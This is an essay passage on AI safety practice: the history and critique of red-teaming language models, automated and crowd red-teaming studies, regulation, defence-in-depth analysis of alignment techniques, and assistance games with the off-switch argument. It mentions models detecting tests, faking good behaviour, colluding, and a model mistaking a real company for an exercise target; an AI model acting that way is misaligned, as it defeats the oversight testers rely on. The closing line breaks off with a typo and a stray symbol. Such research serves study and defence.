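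Safety cases are a worse way to compare developers than fixed tests, because two companies can make different claims about different threats and support them with evidence that outsiders can't see. DARPA adopted the common task framework to avoid relying on researchers' own presentations. Safety cases bring back some of that reliance, since companies currently decide how much of the evidence anyone else can check. Fixed tests remain useful for a first comparison and for finding definite failures. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested.

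## Why does red-teaming an AI usually mean prompting one model?

A benchmark gives every system the same questions, but a red-teamer can choose each question after seeing the last answer, which makes red-teaming a good way to look for failures that nobody has written a test for. Since 2022, AI developers have mostly done it by having people or other models send messages to a single chatbot and try to get it to write something harmful. Military planners and computer security specialists had long used the term "red-teaming" for much broader work.

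### What red teams did before AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to 1812, when the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans.

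Red-teaming spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified systems. A security red team today may test an organisation's software, the locks on its buildings and how readily its employees trust strangers. It may also check whether anyone notices the attack.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, sort these older practices into three families:

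- **Alternative analysis:** a person or team builds the strongest possible case against the prevailing view.
- **Simulation:** people act out an attack or a failure. In a "pre-mortem", for example, planners assume that their plan has already failed and work out why.
- **Vulnerability probes:** testers look for ways to make a real system fail.

AI red-teaming mostly means probing for vulnerabilities, and Singh and colleagues find that people most often do this by prompting. A security specialist they interviewed described a wider job: "It was to tell you that you needed to have a risk assessment."

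AI developers knew of broader forms of red-teaming than prompting one model. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, which looked for security holes and later also for offensive or false output. In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Google's published list of red-team attacks included stealing a model and planting hidden triggers in it. NVIDIA's approach covered the whole development process and included tabletop exercises.

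### Two studies from 2022

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, wanted to prevent failures like that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Hostile users had got Tay to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Tests written by hand were too expensive to cover everything that users might try, so the team, based at DeepMind, automated the work:

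1. One language model wrote questions.
2. The chatbot under test, which had 280 billion parameters, answered them.
3. A smaller model, trained on conversations that people had labelled, flagged the offensive answers.

Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model to provoke more of them. In the most aggressive version, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. An automated tester rewarded only for success can end up repeating one trick instead of trying others.

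Six months later, Anthropic published a study that used people instead. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 workers in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. The team deliberately left "harmful" undefined. It collected 38,961 attacks, each a short conversation, on models of three sizes and four types:

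| Type of model | How it worked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Base model given one sample conversation | No clear trend with size |
| Prompted | Base model given 14 sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant | About as easy to attack as the plain model |
| Best of 16 | Wrote 16 answers, from which a reward model chose the least harmful | Hardest to attack, but often because it was evasive |
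| Preference-trained | Learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly | Harder to attack as size increased |

The last row was the main result, and it was encouraging for a company that planned to build larger models. The workers' choices had also been used to train the reward model on harm, so the exercise produced a safer model as well as a list of failures.

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their work. The attacker and three reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. Anthropic paid most of the workers per set of conversations, and some workers saved time by reusing a template.

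Nobody tried to make the models write harmful code, although the models had learned some Python. The team also acknowledged that, because it tested an assistant, it had not explored harms from other uses of language models, such as recommendation systems or components of larger systems.

### How a hacker contest came to use chatbots

The format reached the public through DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, by an organiser of the conference's AI section, shows that luck played a large part in this. Visitors to the 2022 conference had enjoyed getting image generators to produce things they shouldn't, so the organisers began planning a contest with image models for 2023. They dropped images because a disturbing picture affects people more than a disturbing text.

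Anthropic's study came out just as the organisers were looking for support for their contest. Because a contest to produce hateful text would break DEF CON's code of conduct, they sent the conference managers the study along with statements from AI red-teamers. The managers told them to get the support of some AI companies first. Then ChatGPT appeared, and people began posting its failures online. The companies' lawyers and press officers assumed the organisers wanted to do the same, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the contest.

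A chance conversation with Austin Carson, founder of the non-profit SeedAI, revived the plan. Carson arranged a trial with students at the South by Southwest festival in March, where the organisers met White House staff who liked the idea. Scale, a data company, supplied the platform. Scale already had a secure way to store access keys for the companies' models because it collected human feedback for many of them.

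About 2,200 people took part in the contest at DEF CON in August 2023, testing models from eight developers. They scored points for tasks such as getting a model to insist on a wrong sum or reveal a fake credit card number. The organisers had considered a design like that of DEF CON's medical device lab, where visitors could look for any weakness in real devices. A contest with set challenges was easier for beginners and easier to promote to attendees.

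The event might easily not have happened, but prompting would probably have become the best-known form of AI red-teaming anyway. People started trying to break ChatGPT as soon as it came out, without a contest to encourage them. As CSET points out, anyone can experiment with prompts without access to a model's inner workings. Stealing a model or tampering with its training data takes far more skill and is illegal without the owner's permission.

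### What the rules say

Less than three months after the contest, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which made red-teaming part of US policy and defined the term. European law has its own wording. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had also proposed a definition, and *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, adopts it.

| Text | Key wording | Who has to act |
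| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Probing for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats" | Nobody (voluntary) |
| US order, October 2023 | "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" | Developers of the largest models, until January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, from August 2025 | "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |

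A legal definition can make a practice harder to change, because companies build their procedures around it and changing the definition takes a new political decision. These definitions are too broad to have had much of that effect. None of them mentions prompts, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that the US definition did not even require adversarial methods.

The reporting duties in the US order also covered much more than offensive text. Until official guidance was ready, developers had to report any tests of whether a model could help people obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events by using tools, or copy itself. The order did not last long enough to shape practice much. A later order revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive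 order* describes a later plan for voluntary government testing within 30 days of a model's release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

The European duty, in Article 55 of the AI Act, is still in force and applies to models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU market. Its phrase "of the model" suggests testing a model by itself, not the product or company around it. Recital 114, an explanatory passage that the European Commission publishes with the Act, allows the testing to be internal or independent. A provider could therefore meet the duty with prompts or with something far more ambitious. CSET warned in 2023 that a testing requirement without a shared definition would be "wide open for interpretation". When the law lets companies choose, many will choose the cheapest method, which is usually prompting.

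China provides clearer evidence that rules can narrow red-teaming. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 15 red-teamers there. One received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms that government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. Another had to make sure a social media bot avoided banned words. A tester with such a list has little reason to look for harms that aren't on it.

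### The case against the format

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, including the two from 2022, and found little consistency. Some developers tested once and others in several rounds, using specialists, crowds or language models. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only half of the exercises. Crowds with limited time kept returning to harms that were easy to provoke, so harder risks could go untested.

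Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. They relied on public accounts and accept that companies may do effective work in private. Their evidence therefore shows that an outsider learns very little from the claim "we red-teamed it", but not that prompting fails to find problems.

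In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) ask who does red-teaming and whose idea of harm they apply. They see a repeat of the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers to decide what was harmful and underestimated the harm to women and minorities. The platforms later passed the work to contractors who had little protection. Red-teamers at AI companies may be unable to refuse an assignment or discuss it publicly, and outside experts often receive credits or prestige instead of money.

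This essay is not a field study, but other evidence supports parts of it. When Howard University, a historically Black university, hosted a rehearsal for the DEF CON contest, the organiser lacked the cultural background to grade several entries. The evidence on psychological harm is mixed. Anthropic's workers mostly enjoyed the task, but several of the Chinese red-teamers, some of whom had to label pornographic or violent images, described a heavy mental burden and said that their employers offered little or no support.

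Majumdar and colleagues argue that developers red-team single models and neglect the software, users and institutions around them. They propose involving red teams at seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the project needs AI at all, which a tester given a finished chatbot and a deadline can't usefully ask. The proposal is plausible, but the paper gives no comparison showing that broader teams catch more failures. A company might also assign some of these tasks to its lawyers or product managers instead.

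### What prompting found, and a reform in 2024

Prompting did reveal weaknesses that the tests of the time had missed. In Anthropic's earlier work, the 14 sample conversations had made models less toxic on a fixed set of prompts, but they made no clear difference when people were trying to elicit harmful responses. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than a live conversation. A developer who relied on those prompts would have overestimated how well the sample conversations worked.

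The DeepMind team found problems beyond offensive language. Its chatbot repeated private training data, gave out real people's and hospitals' phone numbers as its own, and spoke more offensively about some groups than others. After one offensive reply, it tended to give more. Automation also makes rare failures easier to see, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies should turn up about 50 times in half a million.

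In 2024, DEF CON's organisers tried to make the exercise more rigorous. CSET (2024) reports that participants tested one model against its model card, a document describing how the model should behave. A flaw counted only if it significantly violated the card. Participants also had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce the bad output, because a chatbot may give a bad answer once by chance and never repeat it. They used Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and judges reviewed every report by hand.

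CSET welcomed the changes but concluded from its conversations at the conference that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing by prompts. Attendees treated attacks on the model's files or the surrounding software as a separate kind of evaluation. The changes had improved the evidence that prompting could provide but had not broadened what red-teaming tested.

### Attacking networks in 2026

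The institute that built Inspect, now named the AI Security Institute, has since begun testing more than chat. It places a model in a simulated company network and has it try to take control. A conversation could not replace this test, because a model's ability to describe an attack is poor evidence of whether it can carry one out.

These tests target a whole network, as the older red teams did, but the attacker is now a model. In 2022 the model was the target, and people attacked it to see whether it would misbehave. The newer tests measure a dangerous ability, namely how much damage the model could do to a network. They don't examine whether the company that built the model is well prepared.

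Tests in which models act can also cause real harm, as the institute's exercise with Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026. This risk strengthens Majumdar and colleagues' case for looking beyond the model. Suppose testers leave a model connected to the internet and it wrongly decides that a real company is part of the exercise. Prompting the model alone would not reveal that combination. A team running a pre-mortem, which starts from the assumption that the exercise has already gone wrong, might well ask about the internet connection.

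So far, red-teaming has added a second branch but mostly kept its original format. Much of the recent research on agents, including the studies of whether refusals carry over to tool use, still consists of prompting one model with some tools attached. But lock-in doesn't explain this well. Shared datasets, free software and public contests did make prompting more attractive to each new user, yet the institute behind one of the main prompting tools also built network tests, without first having to persuade the rest of the field to do the same.

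Red teams are still rarely allowed to question the plan, as they could in the older practice. Ren, Cheon and Li suggest why. Most of their interviewees began testing only after the product had been built, when a serious finding meant expensive changes and a late release. One recalled a manager hinting on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win. In another project, the team showed that it could shut down weather sensors through the system's back end, and its leaders ordered it to stop. Managers would have had the same reasons to resist unwelcome findings if AI red-teaming had never centred on prompts.

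## Do the four defaults reinforce one another?

In 2021, Askell and colleagues showed people who tried out Anthropic's research assistant two answers to each message and usually asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one. The team used the same interface to collect training data and to find out which of two models people preferred, and noted that "a very similar interface" would work for red-teaming. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues built one and asked people to pick the more harmful answer.

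Askell and colleagues also wrote a small set of tests in this format, in which a model picks the better of two answers, and shared it through BIG-bench, a public collection of language-model tests. This simple format therefore served all four defaults.

The defaults of AI safety have mostly been easier to change one at a time than the keyboards and typists David described. They could still reinforce one another if dropping one made the others less useful.

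### Which links are on record?

The link from red-teaming to preference training is the best documented, because Anthropic trained its reward model for harmlessness on red-teamers' choices between two answers. Seeing two answers also gave the red-teamers twice as many chances to catch bad behaviour. Training the reward model required so many comparisons that 17,739 attacks, 46% of the total, targeted a single model, the largest of those prompted with sample conversations.

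The study also used the harmlessness scores as one measure of how well all the models resisted attack. This measure favours the preference-trained models, because they were trained to get high scores of the same kind. The study also reports the red-teamers' own ratings of their success, which are a more independent check.

Published attacks also make later red-teaming easier. DeepMind's automated red-teaming started from an older public set of about 5,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. Anthropic released its much larger set partly so that others could automate red-teaming and train programs to detect harmful text.

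Ganguli and colleagues also document a link from comparisons to refusals. A model can be harmless simply by refusing to help, so raters who look only for harm will tend to reward refusals. Anthropic countered this by collecting separate comparisons for helpfulness and training its reward models on both.

The remaining links are plausible, but they are mostly inferences:

- Chat makes comparison easy, because two short replies fit on one screen. But comparisons had already worked for video clips and summaries. Askell and colleagues also trained reward models on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia, which reduced the number of new human comparisons they needed.
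- Refusals are easy to score, because a program can usually recognise one in a written reply. Scoring is harder in tests of agents, which can refuse in words and act anyway.
- Red-teaming can supply prompts for benchmarks. Ganguli and colleagues list measuring harm among the possible uses of their attacks, but that doesn't show how much later benchmarks relied on them.

Most of the documented links come from one company's work in 2021 and 2022. They show that the parts fit together well, but not that developers have to use them together. Developers have since switched from comparisons to software tests for programming tasks while still selling chat assistants, and Anthropic added tool descriptions to its safety exercises without changing the users' requests.

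The defaults are harder to separate for a team that wants to give up chat. Two runs of an email agent, each a hundred steps long, are much harder to compare at a glance than two replies. A written refusal no longer settles whether the agent behaved well, and a list of hostile prompts doesn't test what the agent does on a network. Such a team may need new comparisons, scores and attacks at about the same time.

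### Safeguards that fail together

Shared parts can be a problem even if researchers are free to stop using them. Developers who don't trust any single method often use several at once, which engineers call defence in depth. This works best if the methods fail under different conditions.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far this is true of seven techniques. They listed seven conditions that might make a technique fail and then argued case by case whether each condition applied. Besides RLHF and AI feedback, the techniques were:

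- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's judgements, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of internal activity linked to qualities such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and a stronger system learns from the combined result.
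- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.

In the table, "yes" means that a technique may fail under the condition.

| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers won't accept extra cost or weaker performance | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
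| AI ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
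| Safety training carries over badly to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

RLHF has five of the seven weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same five, plus collusion. According to Dung and Mai, the weaknesses overlap because all three techniques adjust a pretrained model and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

As with the parts of a safety case, even a partly shared weakness can undo most of the benefit of combining techniques. Suppose three techniques each fail 10% of the time, and half of each one's failures come from a single condition that defeats all three. They would fail together at least 5% of the time, which is 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth technique with the same weakness would hardly lower this rate.

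Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the only weakness the two techniques clearly share is that safety training may carry over badly. However, they knew of no highly capable general system that used debate.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Their table doesn't distinguish remote possibilities from likely failures. It also marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, although they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They set aside safety evaluations, so they don't directly assess benchmarks or red-teaming. These evaluations could also share a weakness with the training methods, because a model that fakes good behaviour might fool both raters and testers.

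The overlap may result partly from path dependence. RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are easy to add because they fit the way developers already train models. A developer who adds safeguards one at a time and always chooses the easiest will therefore tend to collect methods with the same weaknesses, even if each choice is sensible.

### Where the people and the money are

Training and funding can also keep a field using the same methods. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) notes that, across the sciences, doctoral students spend years mastering existing methods, and funders look for preliminary results, which established methods supply most easily. If AI safety courses mainly taught people to train chat models on preferences, run public benchmarks and write hostile prompts, they would help entrench those methods, as typing schools helped entrench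 QWERTY.

There is little direct evidence that the four defaults reinforce one another in AI safety. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Three complained that the field was too close to the leading AI companies. Many safety researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. They may want their employer to win the AI race, and contracts restrict what they can say about the company, in some cases for life. Four interviewees thought that people in the field didn't think independently enough, with some too willing to adopt the views of a few leaders, including Christiano.

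The same interviews give some reason to doubt that the field had become uniform. When McLean asked which research would reduce the risk most, the most popular answer was mechanistic interpretability, with six votes. This research tries to reverse-engineer neural networks and is not one of the four defaults. Four people chose testing models by their outward behaviour, which includes red-teaming. McLean selected people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the numbers don't show how common each view was. They also don't show whether people worked on the research they found promising.

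The interviews don't cover what training programmes teach or how funders divide their grants. Course outlines and grant records from several years would be better evidence. If programmes and funders kept favouring the four defaults long after researchers had found better options, that would suggest lock-in.

Large companies may matter more than grants. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that a small group of corporations controls leading AI research, though this claim is about AI as a whole, not safety work. Dung and Mai think private developers' fear of falling behind makes them unlikely to pay for methods such as Scientist AI, and suggest that publicly funded projects might.

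### One cause instead of several links

The four defaults may have lasted together simply because companies sell chat products. Customers want a chatbot, and companies use comparisons to learn which answers customers like. Benchmark scores help advertise the product, and red-teaming helps companies find embarrassing answers before the public does. In that case, all four would survive even if none made the others more useful.

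Dung and Mai's account of RLHF supports this explanation. They call the method commercially valuable because it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult people, which companies want whether or not they worry about catastrophe. But the defaults did not begin with chat products. Preference training started with simulated robots and Atari games, and benchmarks go back to DARPA's speech contests. Anthropic combined all four defaults in its research more than a year before it released a public chatbot.

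The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Situation | If the defaults hold one another in place | If chat products explain all four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A team replaces one default | It has to rebuild parts of the others | It can leave the others alone |
| Customers move from chat to agents | Safety methods lag well behind the products | Safety methods change along with the products |
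| A research group sells nothing | It still uses all four, because the shared data and tools are there | It uses only those that suit its questions |

The evidence on the first situation favours the common-cause explanation, since developers have replaced parts of preference training without rebuilding the rest. The evidence on the second is less clear. Anthropic's safety exercises lagged behind its products, but fixing this took little effort, which suggests an oversight more than dependence among the defaults. The third is hard to judge because groups that sell nothing still study the models that companies release. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, sells no chatbot and has built both prompting software and simulated networks.

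A detailed account of a team that replaced one default would best distinguish the two explanations, especially if it recorded what else the team had to rebuild and what that took. For now, the common cause seems to explain more than the links between the defaults. The links probably contribute too, mainly because red-teaming supplies data for training.

### Does AI make it cheaper to switch?

Leaving a method is hard in large part because a team must write new code, produce new data and build new tests. AI systems now do a lot of this work, which could make switching easier. But they also speed up work on the established method, so a team that leaves it gives up more progress.

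Suppose a team needs 12 months to rebuild its tools for a new method and makes no progress on the old one in the meantime. The table measures what it gives up in months of progress at the speed it had before AI:

| AI speeds up the old method by | AI speeds up the rebuilding by | Time to rebuild | Progress given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× (no help) | 1× (no help) | 12 months | 12 months |
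| 2× | 2× | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2× | 4× | 3 months | 6 months |
| 2× | 1.2× | 10 months | 20 months |

AI reduces the relative effort of switching only if it speeds up the rebuilding more than the other kind of work.

The best evidence on the size of the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

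The estimate covers improving models, not changing research methods, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Rebuilding a method involves many such tasks, including most of the programming. AI can also produce training data cheaply, as it did for the recent experiments with synthetic documents and advice conversations. But whether a new method makes a model safer often has no clear answer. An established method with accepted benchmarks gives AI systems a score to improve, while a newer method may not have benchmarks. AI may therefore help most with switching between methods that existing tests can compare.

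Computing power also limits how much AI can help a neglected method. METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

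labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI multiplies a team's effective labour by 10 but its computing power stays the same, progress increases only about 3.5-fold (10^0.55). If computing power also increases tenfold, so does progress. The team with the neglected method may get the same AI help as other teams, but it is less likely to get the extra computing power.

Mabrok warns more generally that AI could become a "lock-in amplifier". If scientists use it mainly to get faster results within existing frameworks, those frameworks become more productive and harder to abandon. He believes most research on AI for science already has this aim, though he doesn't measure it.

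Mabrok also gives reasons for hope. AI systems learn from a written record that includes abandoned ideas, so they could match forgotten methods with current problems. Haithem Taha and his colleagues did something similar without AI when they built a new theory of aerodynamic lift on a little-used principle from nineteenth-century mechanics. Mabrok adds that an AI system has no career to protect and no years of training in one method to give up. That removes only some of the obstacles, because people still choose what the system works on and how to score its results.

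For AI safety, much depends on how companies divide the faster research between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

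## Which other research programmes lost ground, and why?

A research programme can lose ground for several reasons, only some of which involve path dependence. The early adoption of a rival may have shut it out, it may have had to wait for better models or tools, practitioners may have absorbed it under another name, or it may not have worked. Five programmes offered AI safety alternatives to its four default ways of working, and their histories differ.

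### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set up a game in which a robot helps a human whose goal it doesn't know. Games of this kind are now called assistance games. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that such a robot has a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off.

Suppose an email assistant has drafted a reply to a customer and estimates a 60% chance that the user wants it sent. Sending a wanted reply is worth 10, sending an unwanted one is worth −8, and doing nothing is worth 0.

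| Assistant's action | Reply wanted (60%) | Reply unwanted (40%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send it now | +10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Ask first, and send it only if the user agrees | +10 | 0 | 6.0 |

Asking is better by 3.2, which is the average loss it avoids (0.4 × 8). The same argument applies to an off switch. A user who decides well will stop the assistant only when its action would do harm, so the assistant gains by leaving the switch alone.

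The result holds only if the machine is unsure and the user decides well. If the user in this example gives the wrong answer more than about 35% of the time, the assistant does better to send the reply without asking. If the assistant is 99% sure at the start, it isn't worth asking a user who errs even 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

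Assistance games turned out to be very hard to solve. The machine has to consider every goal the user might have and predict how the user will respond to each of its actions. For years, researchers studied games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved somewhat larger games about cooking, but its methods were still far from handling real-world problems. In the cooking games, the human sometimes did best to wait, because picking up an ingredient might have misled the robot about the recipe.

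Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *AssistanceZero*. Their assistant helped people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible houses the player had in mind. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. The team's own algorithm learned to predict the house and the player's next moves, and then planned ahead. It practised with a simulated player based partly on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

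Real players rated this assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The team didn't compare it with full preference training, which is hard to apply to Minecraft because a rater can't easily say whether one step to the left is better than one step up.

Language models can now simulate the user, which removes one of the old obstacles. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that lists several things a user might mean and simulates how the user would answer a question. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth the trouble of answering. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a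 fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort. All the users in these tests were simulated.

Agents can also learn bad habits from simulated users. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent rewarded for gaining information learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user always did.

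Most assistance games still can't be solved exactly, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that a robot can solve in one step. In the paper's example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. The robot is 70% sure that the person wants the second shape. The person then places a block sideways, which is the only sensible move for the first shape but one of two for the second. This doubles the odds of the first shape from 30:70 to 60:70, which raises its probability to only 46%. The robot therefore builds the wrong shape, and no move by the person can prevent it. If the robot instead assumes that the person chooses moves to reveal the goal, it can infer from the sideways block that the person wants the first shape.

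I would be misleading to blame preference training for most of this slow progress. ಠ
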